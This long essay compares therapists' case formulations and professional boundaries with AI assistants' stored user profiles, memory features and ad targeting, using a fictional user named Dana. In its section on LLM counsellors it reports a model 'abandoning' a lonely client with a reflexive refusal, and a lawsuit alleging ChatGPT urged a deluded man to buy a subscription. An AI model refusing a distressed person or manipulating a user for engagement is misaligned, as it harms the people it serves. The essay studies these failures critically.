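# What psychotherapy's boundaries teach about AI assistants that keep detailed profiles of their users

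## Background: the therapist's model of a client and the assistant's profile of a user

Psychotherapists and AI assistants with long-term memory both build up a detailed picture of one person over many conversations. The therapist's picture is called the case formulation, and training and professional rules govern its use. Therapists learn to treat it as provisional, to avoid pressing it on the client, and not to use what they know for their own advantage. The assistant's picture, called the user profile, is everything the assistant stores or infers about one person and can use in later conversations. User profiles are much newer than case formulations. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) can all carry information about a user from one conversation into the next, so a single product may hold details of someone's job, diet, family quarrels and bad nights. The people who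 design or judge these assistants now face questions about user profiles that therapists have argued over for decades in their own work.

### What a case formulation contains

A case formulation is a therapist's working hypothesis about what causes a client's problems and what keeps them going. It differs from a diagnosis, which does little on its own to explain why a particular person fell ill at a particular time. Macneil, Hasty and colleagues (2012) point out in *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?* that two people with the same diagnosis can have few symptoms in common, or none.

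Macneil and colleagues describe a popular template, the "Five Ps". The presenting problem is the difficulty as it shows up in the person's life. Someone with borderline personality disorder, for example, may be unable to hold down a job or may have erratic friendships. Predisposing factors made the person vulnerable, such as a family history of mental illness or a childhood trauma. Precipitating factors, such as a debt or a legal dispute, came shortly before the trouble began. Perpetuating factors keep it going. For example, an anxious person who avoids whatever frightens them never finds out that they could have coped, so the anxiety persists. Protective factors are the person's strengths and supports, which Macneil and colleagues say clinicians have traditionally neglected.

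A therapist's model of a client starts with an assessment. Under the practice guidelines in *Reflecting on Psychotherapy Practice for Psychologists*, the psychologist asks about symptoms, life situation, medical conditions and earlier treatment before settling on an initial account of the case. That account is provisional. Macneil and colleagues quote the psychologist Jacqueline Persons, who describes treatment as a continuous process of "proposing, testing, re-evaluating, revising, rejecting" formulations. Suppose a therapist suspects that a client's withdrawal from friends is contributing to a low mood. They can plan for the client to spend a few evenings with friends and see whether the mood improves. If it doesn't, the hypothesis is less likely and the therapist should consider other explanations.

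Psychologists disagree about how useful formulation is, as the British Psychological Society's *Assessment, formulation, and diagnosis guidelines (adults)* (2025) acknowledge. One reason for doubt is that two competent clinicians may write different formulations of the same person. *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* (Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues, 2019) measured how much they differ. Experienced clinicians in Norway listened to a two-hour interview with a patient, then each wrote a formulation independently. They produced 425 formulations for 100 patients. Raters compared the formulations in pairs on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that half the phrases agree in meaning. Pairs about the same patient averaged 4.6 and pairs about different patients 1.9, so clinicians who heard the same interview were clearly describing the same person.

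The clinicians agreed less about explanations than about events. Matched pairs averaged 4.8 on the life events that had made the patient vulnerable and 3.9 on the inferred mechanism, the explanation that ties those events to the symptoms. For one patient, both formulations record an authoritarian father and long-standing trouble with decisions. The first clinician stressed the patient's fear of being limited by responsibility, and guilt about avoiding it. The second saw someone who has difficulty with aggression and becomes anxious and depressed when disappointed.

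These were seven colleagues on one research team, all with psychodynamic training and at least ten years of practice, and a more mixed group would probably agree less. The quality of formulations also seems more uneven in ordinary practice. In an earlier study of 115 mental health professionals that Sørbye and colleagues cite, only 44% of the formulations were "good enough". Formulations depend more on who wrote them as they move from describing what happened to explaining why.

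### Holding a hypothesis and saying it aloud

A therapist can hold a hypothesis for months without telling the client. When the therapist voices it, it becomes an interpretation, which offers the client a meaning or pattern that the client has not put into words. An interpretation can be encouraging. In the session at the centre of *Doing-together with words*, a client describes feeling helpless and the therapist replies that she has strength she is unaware of. He is giving his own view of her rather than restating hers.

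Researchers on couple therapy have tried to define where the line falls. The scale in *Empathic Conjectures in Emotionally Focused Couple Therapy (EFCT)* grades a therapist's guesses from 0 to 4 by how far they are from what the client said. At 1, an observer immediately sees the match with the client's words. At 3, there may be no explicit match, and the guess rests on the therapist's sense of what the client is feeling. At 4, the observer can find no match, because the therapist is trying to tell clients something they did not know about themselves. On this scale, "interpretation" is used only for grade 4, a slightly narrower meaning than the definition above.

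An example in *Manual for transference work scale*, a guide for researchers who rate therapy sessions, shows why the difference between holding an idea about a patient and voicing it matters. Three weeks into therapy, a patient reports feeling less anxious, especially when the therapist opens the door and calls. The therapist replies that the patient unconsciously fears rejection, and fears being as uninteresting to the therapist as to the patient's mother. The manual faults this reply as driven by theory and out of step with the patient's description of the situation. The therapist's idea might be right, and it would have done no harm in the therapist's notes, since later sessions could have supported or refuted it. By saying it aloud in week three, the therapist treats the patient's report of feeling better as evidence of a hidden fear.

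Timing is therefore part of the technique. *Strengths and Limits of Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS)*, a review of studies that coded what therapists do in sessions, finds that therapists make interpretive remarks mostly in the second half of therapy. This fits the theory that a therapist should wait until the relationship is secure enough for the client to take in such a remark, and that clients who hear one too early may quit.

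Many therapists draw up the formulation with the client, but it can still be distressing. Macneil and colleagues describe a study of people in cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis. Most came away from their formulation with more hope and understanding, but some found it saddening, upsetting or worrying. The formulations left out the person's strengths, and Macneil and colleagues suspect that including them would have helped.

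### The alliance and the limits around it

What a client will accept from a therapist depends on how well the two get on, which researchers measure as the therapeutic alliance. The psychologist Edward Bordin (1979) divided the alliance into three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement that the tasks of therapy will serve those goals, and a personal bond between client and therapist. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short form has twelve items, four for each part, and client and therapist fill in separate versions. Researchers are interested in the alliance mainly because it predicts how well therapy turns out.

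The therapist's version and the client's often differ. Li and colleagues studied 793 text-based counselling sessions from a Chinese online platform, and counsellors rated the alliance in more than 700 of them. The counsellors' ratings correlated with their clients' at only 0.30 for goals, 0.30 for tasks and 0.22 for the bond, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On these figures, a counsellor who thinks a session went well has rather weak evidence that the client agrees.

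Professional boundaries are the limits that keep a therapist's relationship with a client to its purpose. They cover session times, fees, gifts, touch, contact between sessions and how much therapists reveal about themselves. They exist because clients tell the therapist things that few other people know, often while in distress, and learn little in return. This makes it hard for clients to notice or object when the therapist starts to serve some other interest. A boundary crossing is a departure from the usual limits that may be harmless or even helpful, such as visiting a client in hospital. A boundary violation harms or exploits the client, and the standard example is a sexual relationship. A dual role is a second relationship with the same person, such as employer or seller, that can conflict with the first. For example, a therapist who earns commission on the supplements she recommends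 has a second, financial reason to recommend them that the client doesn't know about.

### How an assistant builds a profile

An assistant builds its profile of a user from whatever the user types, without an assessment interview and usually without an agreed goal.

The process starts with extraction, in which software reads the conversation and writes down short statements about the user. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, released by OpenAI in April 2024, mostly saved information only after a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. Current systems need less prompting. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics during a conversation, so if a user mentions that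 a deadline has moved, the next conversation uses the new date. By default, Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health.

The system then stores these statements as text, separately from the chats they came from. As a result, deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily delete the memory the system made from it, which users may not expect.

Assistants also summarise users' past chats. Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, rewrites its summary every 24 hours. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming", a background process that goes through many past conversations and produces an updated summary. OpenAI introduced it in April 2025 to supplement the saved list, then rebuilt the whole memory system around it in 2026. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

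The system may also infer attributes that the user never stated. The General User Model (GUM), a research design, does this openly. It records what a person does on a computer, generates statements about the person, each with a confidence level, and revises them as it records more. Of the designs discussed here, it comes closest to how a therapist treats a formulation.

The last step happens when the user asks something. The system puts a selection from the profile into the model's context, the text that the model processes before it produces an answer. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version as a formula. The memory store of user *u* is a set of statements, *M*ᵤ = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}. When the user sends a query *q*, the system builds the prompt

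*p* = [*M*ᵤ ∥ *q*]

where ∥ means joining the two texts end to end, and the model generates its answer from *p*. The same model serves every user, and what varies is the text in front of the question. If that text includes "the user is vegetarian", a request for dinner ideas works much as if the user had typed the fact again.

Deployed products can be more selective than the formula. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and Claude can also search old chats. Users can see some of what is stored. Claude's settings list every topic it has saved. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google began rolling out a page in November 2026 where users can view, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. ChatGPT's summary is high-level and may leave details out.

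### Memory and inference

The word "memory" on a settings page can cover both what a user has told an assistant and what the assistant has inferred. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* with an example in which Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email asking her manager for sick leave. She doesn't mention her position at work, how she gets on with her manager, or what is wrong with her, but a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind these assistants, can make a plausible guess at all three.

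A memory, in this usage, is a stored fact that the user stated, kept word for word or in paraphrase, such as that Alice asked for help with a sick-leave email. An inference is a conclusion about the user that the user did not state, such as that Alice is on uneasy terms with her manager. Monteiro and colleagues describe the path as two hops, from messages to facts and from facts to conclusions. For the second hop, the model adds general knowledge, not found in the messages, about workplaces and the sort of people who write such emails. The resulting guess can be wrong about Alice even if it is right about most people in her position.

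Monteiro and colleagues built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that shows how it gets from a user's messages to observations, and from observations to conclusions. In their example, a user asks for help editing a sick-leave note, mentions waking up with a fever again, and offers to send a client some work that night. The tool lists these details as observations and infers from them "May feel work pressure while sick", with 78% confidence, and a possible ongoing health problem. A reader can trace each conclusion back to the messages behind it and decide whether they support it.

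Commercial assistants offer less of this. ChatGPT can show some of the sources behind a personalised answer, but neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's describes any label that separates what the user stated from what the system concluded. An inference can also affect an answer without being stored. A model with "asked for sick leave" and "fever again" in its context can draw the conclusion while it writes an answer, and the user will find no entry to correct.

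*From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, by Jewell, McAlister and colleagues, compares the memory of AI mental health tools with a therapist's understanding of a client. It argues that most of these tools record what a user talks about and how the user likes to be addressed. A tool may record that someone often discusses work stress but not whether the stress has been getting worse for a month, which a clinician would want to know. The paper is a viewpoint piece with no trial behind it, and some of its authors work for Yuna Health, whose product serves as its example. The distinction is still useful, and it applies to general-purpose assistants too. When OpenAI explains how ChatGPT's newer memory stays current, its example is an entry that changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". That update is useful but requires only knowing the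 date, whereas a therapist revises a formulation because something the client said or did counted against it.

### Dana's profile

A fictional user, Dana, makes the difficulty concrete. She uses a general-purpose assistant with memory switched on, and her profile has five entries.

| Entry | Status |
|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Stated |
| Nurse on night shifts | Stated |
| Three messages at 3 a.m. about exhaustion | Observed |
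| May be depressed | Inferred |
| Avoids conflict with her partner | Inferred |

The first is the easy case because Dana told the assistant directly, being vegetarian rarely embarrasses anyone, and knowing it improves the recipes. OpenAI and Pulipaka and colleagues both use vegetarianism as an example of what memory is good for.

The third entry is harder to classify. Dana described the exhaustion herself, but the times come from the server's clock, and she may never have noticed that she sent three such messages. The meaning of those times depends on the second entry, because a run of messages at 3 a.m. suggests insomnia for most people, but 3 a.m. is the middle of the working day for a nurse on nights.

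The fourth entry is therefore weakly supported. Depression would explain the messages, but so would night work, a physical illness or a bad month on the ward. A therapist with the same suspicion would ask Dana about her mood, her appetite and how she sleeps on her days off before giving it much weight, but the assistant hasn't asked her anything. If the guess is right, though, it matters more than everything else in the profile combined.

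The fifth could rest on just a couple of requests to soften a text message. It also describes a relationship with someone who has never used Dana's account and cannot give their side. If it is wrong and stays in the profile, it may bias every later answer about her partner, and Dana would have no obvious way to tell.

Which of these entries should the assistant keep, use, mention or leave unsaid?

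## Judging which lessons from therapy carry over

If Dana were in therapy, her therapist would have rules for answering that question. Some of those rules may exist for reasons that don't apply to software, so deciding which ones carry over requires knowing why each one works. The therapeutic alliance is a good place to start because researchers have studied it in therapy for decades and have also tried to measure it with chatbots.

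### How well the alliance predicts improvement

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 295 independent samples covering about 30,000 clients. Clients with a stronger alliance with their therapist tended to have better outcomes. The correlation was 0.278, and only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation.

Squaring the correlation of 0.278 gives the share of the variation in clients' outcomes that goes with variation in the alliance, roughly 8%. The other 92% goes with everything else, including how ill clients were at the start and errors in measurement. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 in 100 clients in the half with stronger alliances would have a better outcome than the typical client, compared with 41 in 100 in the half with weaker ones. That difference is real across thousands of people, but it is a poor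 guide to how any one client will fare.

The correlation between alliance and outcome also varies. It was 0.14 for people in treatment for substance use and 0.32 for people with borderline personality disorder. It was 0.22 for alliance ratings from the first five sessions and 0.30 for ratings from the last few. Late ratings probably reflect, in part, how well therapy has already gone.

That raises the main dispute in this research, which is whether a good alliance makes clients better or whether clients who are getting better come to like their therapist. Medicine would settle such a question with a randomised trial. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* explains why that method fits badly here. A trial of an antibiotic can ignore the relationship between doctor and patient because the drug kills bacteria whoever prescribes it. In psychotherapy, the relationship is the treatment under test, and nobody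 can ethically assign clients to a bad one.

The evidence for a causal effect is therefore indirect. Flückiger and colleagues found 66 studies that reported the correlation both before and after adjusting for things like severity at intake and early improvement, and the adjustment lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.22. In other studies, which tracked the same client from session to session, changes in the alliance came before changes in symptoms. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which is hard to explain if improvement alone produces the alliance. None of this rules out some other cause that researchers failed to measure. The alliance most likely does help by a modest amount, though nobody has established exactly how much.

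This is a weak reason for designers to make an assistant likeable, because the effect is small even in therapy and liking is only one part of what the questionnaires measure.

### What happens when the contact is thinner

Studies of remote therapy give some idea of which parts of the alliance matter when client and therapist don't share a room. Flückiger and colleagues analysed 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or phone and found a correlation between alliance and outcome of 0.275, almost the same as for face-to-face therapy. A later meta-analysis, *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), covers 40 samples and 2,864 people and reports a lower correlation of 0.21. Agreement on tasks correlated with outcome at 0.25, agreement on goals at 0.19 and the bond at 0.12. Squaring these correlations gives about 6% of the variation in outcome for tasks and between 1% and 2% for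 the bond.

Chatbots are further removed from traditional therapy. Researchers call a user's alliance with one a "digital therapeutic alliance", but *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 studies, found no standard definition. Several of the studies simply gave chatbot users the Working Alliance Inventory. Users of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, reported a bond comparable to that in face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In another study, people rated their alliance with a conversational AI much higher than others rated theirs with a self-help book. In a third, some users felt reassured and connected, while others couldn't form a bond because the conversation kept going wrong.

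It is unclear what such scores mean. Alliance questionnaires contain items like "My therapist and I respect each other" and "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare". A user can agree with both about a chatbot, but the first describes both parties and only the user answers the questionnaire. In *A bridge, not a destination*, Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026) note the worry that users may be projecting human qualities onto the system.

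Bélisle-Pipon (2026) goes further in *Fatal deception*, arguing that the bond feels real to the user while the system has no moral or legal duty to protect them. He says this leads to a therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake a tool's purpose, overestimating its power to treat them and underestimating its limits. His article is an opinion piece, and its cases come from seven lawsuits against OpenAI that no court had decided when he wrote.

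The objection about projection is weaker than it looks as a point about prediction, because human therapy also involves a good deal of projection. In the Chinese counselling study described earlier, counsellors and clients often disagreed about their bond. Yet in Flückiger and colleagues' data, the client's rating predicts outcome about as well as the therapist's (0.25 against 0.22). Apparently, a client's sense of being understood can do some good whether or not the therapist shares it.

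The objection is much stronger as a point about trust. A therapist who feels nothing for a client still has to act in that client's interest, and the client relies on that obligation without thinking about it. A high score for a chatbot shows that users are ready to confide in it and be influenced by it, but not that the system or the company behind it is obliged to act in their interest.

### What users themselves describe

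In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) studied what people write about AI support when no researcher has asked them. They filtered 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit down to 5,126 about using AI for therapy or emotional support. Language models then coded each post for sentiment towards the AI and for the three parts of the alliance.

Sentiment was strongly associated with agreement on tasks (Cramér's V of 0.93, where 0 is no association and 1 is perfect association) and on goals (0.79), but only weakly with the strength of the bond (0.12). Some people described a strong bond and were unhappy about it, often because they felt addicted or too attached. Posts about companionship and seeking reassurance were more often negative than posts about practical help or recovery.

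A figure of 0.93 is too high to take at face value. The coding instructions counted the task as "aligned" if the AI was helping with things like coping or journaling, and sentiment as positive if the user was positive about the experience. A post that says "it helped me calm down" earns both labels, so the study is partly comparing a judgement with itself. Aghakhani and Rezapour also left out neutral posts, the largest group, which tends to push the figure up. When two people coded the same 100 posts, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate on some measures (Cohen's kappa between 0.37 and 0.60). People who post about AI on a mental health forum may also do so because something went very well or very badly.

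The ranking is more believable than the numbers because the 2026 meta-analysis, which used questionnaires and clinical outcomes instead of forum posts, also put tasks first, goals second and bond last. Whether an assistant does the job the user came for seems to matter more than whether the user feels close to it.

### Models in the counsellor's chair

The most direct way to compare an assistant with a therapist is to have it act as one. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports on 18 months of doing this. Seven peer counsellors trained in CBT wrote prompts that told language models to follow its methods, then talked about themselves with the models in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from real, published transcripts.

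The researchers used these sessions to list 15 kinds of ethical violation in five groups: ignoring the person's context, collaborating poorly, feigning empathy, discriminating unfairly, and handling risk badly. In one session, a client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The model repeated the belief to her and called it a heavy burden, and all three psychologists objected that it had reinforced the belief without questioning it. In another, a user from the Global South was upset at having hurt her mother by breaking the family's rules. The model assured her that her worth didn't depend on other people, which didn't address what was troubling her.

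The list shows what can go wrong but not how often, and it doesn't compare the models with human counsellors. The models were also old, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, so current systems may do better on some items. The list is mainly useful here for separating two kinds of failure. Some failures, such as not referring a client to someone better qualified, matter because the model has taken on a counsellor's job. Others would do harm in any conversation. For example, a model that treats a guess about how a user's father feels as fact can hurt the user, even if they only wanted help choosing his birthday present.

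In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave the same scripted messages to 17 licensed therapists and to the May 2024 versions of several chatbots. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions. The chatbots asked 3.4 times, made 7.4 suggestions and wrote more than three times as many words. An adviser who makes suggestions before asking questions has to guess at the missing details. A chatbot with a user profile may base some of those guesses on a conversation the user had weeks ago and has forgotten.

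### Where the assistant differs from a therapist

**Licence and supervision.** A licensing board can stop a therapist from practising, and a therapist who is unsure about a formulation can take it to a supervisor. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that no such system covers language models acting as counsellors. People can sue the company, but only after the harm is done. If an assistant infers that Dana avoids conflict with her partner, probably no one will check that inference. This calls for more caution, and designers have to build it into the assistant because no profession enforces it.

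Therapy usually happens at a set time, so the client manages most of the week without the therapist, and the therapist has time to think between sessions. An assistant answers at once, at any hour, for as long as the user likes. Heavy use and the dependence it can bring therefore call for more caution than in therapy, but any single conversation calls for less, since the user can close the window without offending anyone or paying for a missed session.

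**Starting with ordinary tasks.** Someone who books a therapist expects questions about their state of mind, but Dana wanted recipes. Most of her requests carry little risk, so they need less caution than clinical material does. But she never agreed to a psychological assessment, and an inference about her mood will surprise her more than it would surprise a therapy client. Bélisle-Pipon adds that routine use builds trust, and that reliance can grow out of it unnoticed. In one of the lawsuits he describes, a 17-year-old who later died by suicide had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

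A therapist and client agree on a treatment goal, which helps the therapist decide which hypotheses to pursue and gives the therapist some permission to say unwelcome things in its service. An assistant has no agreed treatment goal, and it has no such permission unless the user grants it. It does have the goal of the user's current request, which is usually clear, and it can act on that goal without special care. It needs a great deal of care when acting on a goal the user never set, such as improving Dana's relationship while she asks about her rota.

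**One system for millions of people.** A therapist with a bad habit can harm a few dozen clients at a time. If an assistant's rule for inferring depression from late-night messages is wrong about one user in fifty, it produces 200,000 false entries among ten million users. Scale therefore makes it more important to choose defaults carefully. It also makes some mistakes easier to catch and fix, because a company can test a rule on thousands of cases before release and correct it for everyone in a day.

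**A commercial owner.** Therapists have financial interests too, since those in private practice earn more when clients stay longer. But their codes forbid them to exploit clients, and clients know who receives the fee. An assistant's owner may gain from subscriptions, advertising or longer use in ways the user can't see. One complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT urged a man with delusions about a mathematical discovery to buy a subscription so that they could continue the work. Bélisle-Pipon believes that companies optimise these systems for engagement, but he infers this largely from the lawsuits, and it remains unproven. The conflict of interest exists whether or not a company acts on it, so more caution is needed.

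### The case against borrowing from therapy

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say therapy is the wrong model. Most people want an answer from an assistant, and the habits of a good therapist would get in their way. The chatbots in Scholich and colleagues' study made too many suggestions for a counselling session, but someone planning a dinner would want them all. Some proposed safeguards would do harm if companies applied them to everyone. Bélisle-Pipon recommends compulsory timeouts and message caps for excessive use, which could cut off a novelist on a deadline as easily as someone in trouble.

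Caution can also do harm. One of the violations Iftikhar and colleagues list is "abandonment". A client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed, and the model replied that it couldn't help and that the client should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. One psychologist called this a further rejection of someone already distressed about being rejected, though a company might well describe the same reply as a safety feature.

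Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga analysed 7,949 YouTube comments on AI and mental health and found that people valued these tools because they were immediate and cheap and offered a low-risk place to talk. The researchers argue that users manage the tools they distrust, for example by asking for harsher criticism or withholding identifying details. Treating such people as patients who need protection from their own choices would be paternalistic.

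This is a good argument against importing a therapist's manner, but a weaker one against the rules that protect a client's ability to choose, because people can only manage what they know about. A user can withhold her name, but she can't correct an inference she has never seen. People also differ in how well they can manage. The peer counsellors in Iftikhar and colleagues' study could steer a model back when it went wrong, and one of them attributed this to being "knowledgeable enough".

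### A test for each lesson

Both sides of this argument can be right about different rules, so each rule needs its own check. This means identifying the harm the rule prevents in therapy and what causes that harm. If the same cause can produce the same harm between an assistant and its user, the rule carries over, whatever the assistant is called.

A product's name is a poor guide to which lessons from therapy apply to it. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a character called "Therapist" on Character.AI, a platform for AI personas, which claimed to be a licensed counsellor alongside a small notice to treat everything it said as fiction. It had no licence, and people confided in it despite the notice. Likewise, a company can't avoid a lesson from therapy by calling its product a productivity tool.

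Therapists are supposed to be wary of expensive gifts from clients, because a gift can make a therapist reluctant to say something the client won't like and can leave the client feeling owed. A user can't put an assistant in their debt this way, so assistants don't need this rule.

The rule that a formulation must stay provisional applies in full to AI assistants. It exists because explanations go beyond the evidence, even when experienced clinicians write them. A profile entry such as "Avoids conflict with her partner" does the same when it is based on a couple of softened text messages.

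The fixed hour carries over only in part. It protects the therapist's time, which an assistant doesn't need. It also keeps therapy from crowding out the rest of the client's life, and an assistant could crowd out the rest of a user's life too. So there's no reason to refuse Dana help just because it's 3 a.m., but there may be a reason to care if the assistant becomes the only one she talks to.

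## Fixing the assistant's role and who else may use the profile

Dana's assistant finds recipes for her, answers her at 3 a.m. and could soon order her groceries. On a free plan, it may also show her advertisements. A psychologist who did all of this for one client could lose their licence. Whether an assistant's roles also need to be kept separate depends on what goes wrong when a therapist mixes roles.

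### Crossings and violations

The psychiatrists Thomas Gutheil and Glen Gabbard distinguished boundary crossings from boundary violations in 1993, and courts and licensing boards have used the distinction widely since. Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a crossing in which a therapist driving home in a snowstorm sees his last patient of the day struggling through deep drifts on foot and offers a lift. Leaving the patient in the snow would do little to help the treatment, though a strict board might object to any meeting outside the office.

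The therapist handles this small favour carefully. He doesn't continue the session in the car or talk about his own life. At the next appointment he asks how the patient felt about the lift, and he writes down what happened and his reasons for the decision.

The same act can be a crossing in one case and a violation in another. A therapist who mentions being unmarried may be helping a very ill patient to trust them or starting a seduction. Following a patient into a public toilet can be a proper late step in behavioural therapy for someone who can't urinate in public, if the patient has agreed, though it would normally be alarming. So a board has to ask what the patient consented to, whose needs the act served and how it affected the patient. Good intentions don't settle the matter, since even helping a patient up after a fall can bring back memories of abuse.

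Patients start most boundary transgressions, according to Psychiatric Times, but only the therapist is liable for them, because only the therapist is bound by a professional code. Some therapists who have given in once feel they have to go on because they fear the patient will report them, but they can always admit the mistake, apologise and return to a professional relationship.

This rule is too strict to apply to an assistant unchanged. Therapists can't rely on a client's invitation, partly because the wish behind it may be part of the problem they are treating. Dana's wish for a shopping assistant that remembers her diet is an ordinary consumer choice, and her agreement should normally be enough. But if she tells the assistant at a low moment that it is her only friend and can use anything it knows about her, the company shouldn't treat that as permission to sell to her. The company designed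 the roles and knows where the data goes, while Dana can see little of either.

### The rule on second roles

The American Psychological Association (APA) covers dual roles, which it calls "multiple relationships", in Standard 3.05 of its ethics code. A psychologist has a multiple relationship when they are in a professional role with someone and also hold another role with that person, have a relationship with someone close to that person, or promise a future relationship with either. Psychologists must not enter a multiple relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or that otherwise risks exploiting or harming the client. The code allows those that carry no such risk. A psychologist in a small town can buy bread from a client who runs the only bakery, but probably shouldn't invest in the business.

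The American Psychological Association (APA) is revising this wording, which took effect in 2017. The December 2024 draft of the APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) keeps the same basic test but widens the standard to "Multiple Relationships, Roles, and Parties". Public comment on the draft closed in March 2025. The August 2026 convention programme, in the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still refers to a "current draft". In October 2026, the APA's *Welcome to APA's Portal for Comments* invited views on a resolution about child maltreatment but not on the ethics code. The 2017 rule therefore appears to be still in force.

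The American Psychological Association draft's addition of "parties" suits assistants well, because a company that sells advertising has both the user and the advertiser as customers, and they can want different things from the same conversation. The draft would also have psychologists tell people, before any service begins, who the client is, how the psychologist will probably use the information and who will have access to it. Few people who ask a chatbot everyday questions know these things about it.

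Talking to the assistant won't reveal much about who else may use the profile, because a chatbot can describe its role correctly while its platform sends the conversation somewhere the user never considered. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) devised a checklist that gives a therapy chatbot credit for presenting itself as support rather than as a friend or partner, and for avoiding undisclosed advertisements. They played two fictional clients with depression and asked four popular chatbots in OpenAI's GPT store questions such as "Are you my friend?" All four scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on the section covering alliance and boundaries, but Sobowale and Humphrey judged their handling of privacy and safety inadequate.

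### How a fact moves between roles

Suppose Dana asks the assistant for a lasagne recipe she can freeze and mentions that she works nights. The memory system saves "works night shifts" but not the lasagne request. A week later, without the fact leaving the company, the shopping feature can use it to choose a delivery slot when she is awake, and an advertising system with access to memory can use it to show her an advertisement for blackout curtains.

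The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people judge privacy by whether information moves in a way that fits the setting where they gave it. By that standard, the delivery slot is fine and the curtains are debatable. An advertisement for a sleep supplement is much harder to defend if Dana mentioned her night shifts while describing how exhausted and low she felt. The stored entry may be identical in all these cases, because extraction has removed the setting that Dana would use to tell them apart.

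A therapist with two roles can at least notice the conflict, because one person holds both. In a software company, separate teams may build the memory, the shopping feature and the advertising system, all drawing on the same profile, and perhaps none of them ever decides whether something a user said in confidence should be used to sell them things.

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged something similar at BetterHelp, an online counselling company. It said BetterHelp had passed clients' email addresses and information from their health questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising, after promising to keep such data private. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle and admitted no wrongdoing. Its counsellors could not have prevented this by following every rule in the code, because the data moved through the company's marketing.

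An advertiser can also learn about a user without receiving a record. If an advertiser aims a campaign at people asking about night work and Dana clicks on it, the advertiser can guess that she asked about night work, and the guess is more reliable when the targeting is narrow.

### Advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports further launches in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. The more expensive plans have no ads.

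An assistant can choose advertisements based on the current conversation, as when someone asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an advertisement for a mattress company below the answer. It can also use the profile. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* confirms that if a user has personalised advertising switched on, the system can draw on past chats, memory and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements. Users can turn this off and still see advertisements based on the current chat. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU privacy policy is stricter, requiring the user's consent for personalised advertising that uses earlier chats.

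OpenAI doesn't give advertisers chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises a test by the news site 404 Media, which bought advertisements and found that advertisers can upload email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match to ChatGPT users. OpenAI replied that such targeting requires at least 25,000 matched users and that advertisers can't see who matched. This is a reasonable protection against singling out one person, but a large retailer could fairly easily assemble a list of 25,000 people who once bought a sleep remedy.

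OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of some conversations. At launch it excluded sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics". The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) has a more detailed list, most of which would be familiar to a therapist. It rules out advertisements in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, or about significant mental distress. It also excludes conversations that show grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

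Yet a passing reference to such a subject doesn't necessarily keep advertisements out of a conversation. If Dana is planning a week of dinners and mentions that she and her partner have been fighting, an advertisement might still appear. OpenAI also now accepts some advertisers it once excluded. Approved companies in the US can advertise dietary supplements, health insurance, medical tests and personal loans, among other things. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August, so the rules a user read in spring would have been out of date by autumn.

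The exclusions have a larger gap. They govern where an advertisement may appear, but OpenAI doesn't list any subjects in memory that the system must ignore when it chooses an advertisement for a different, harmless conversation. Dana's 3 a.m. messages could be free of advertisements and still influence which ones she sees when she asks about soup the next day. OpenAI may well filter such material, but it doesn't promise to in its help page or advertising policies.

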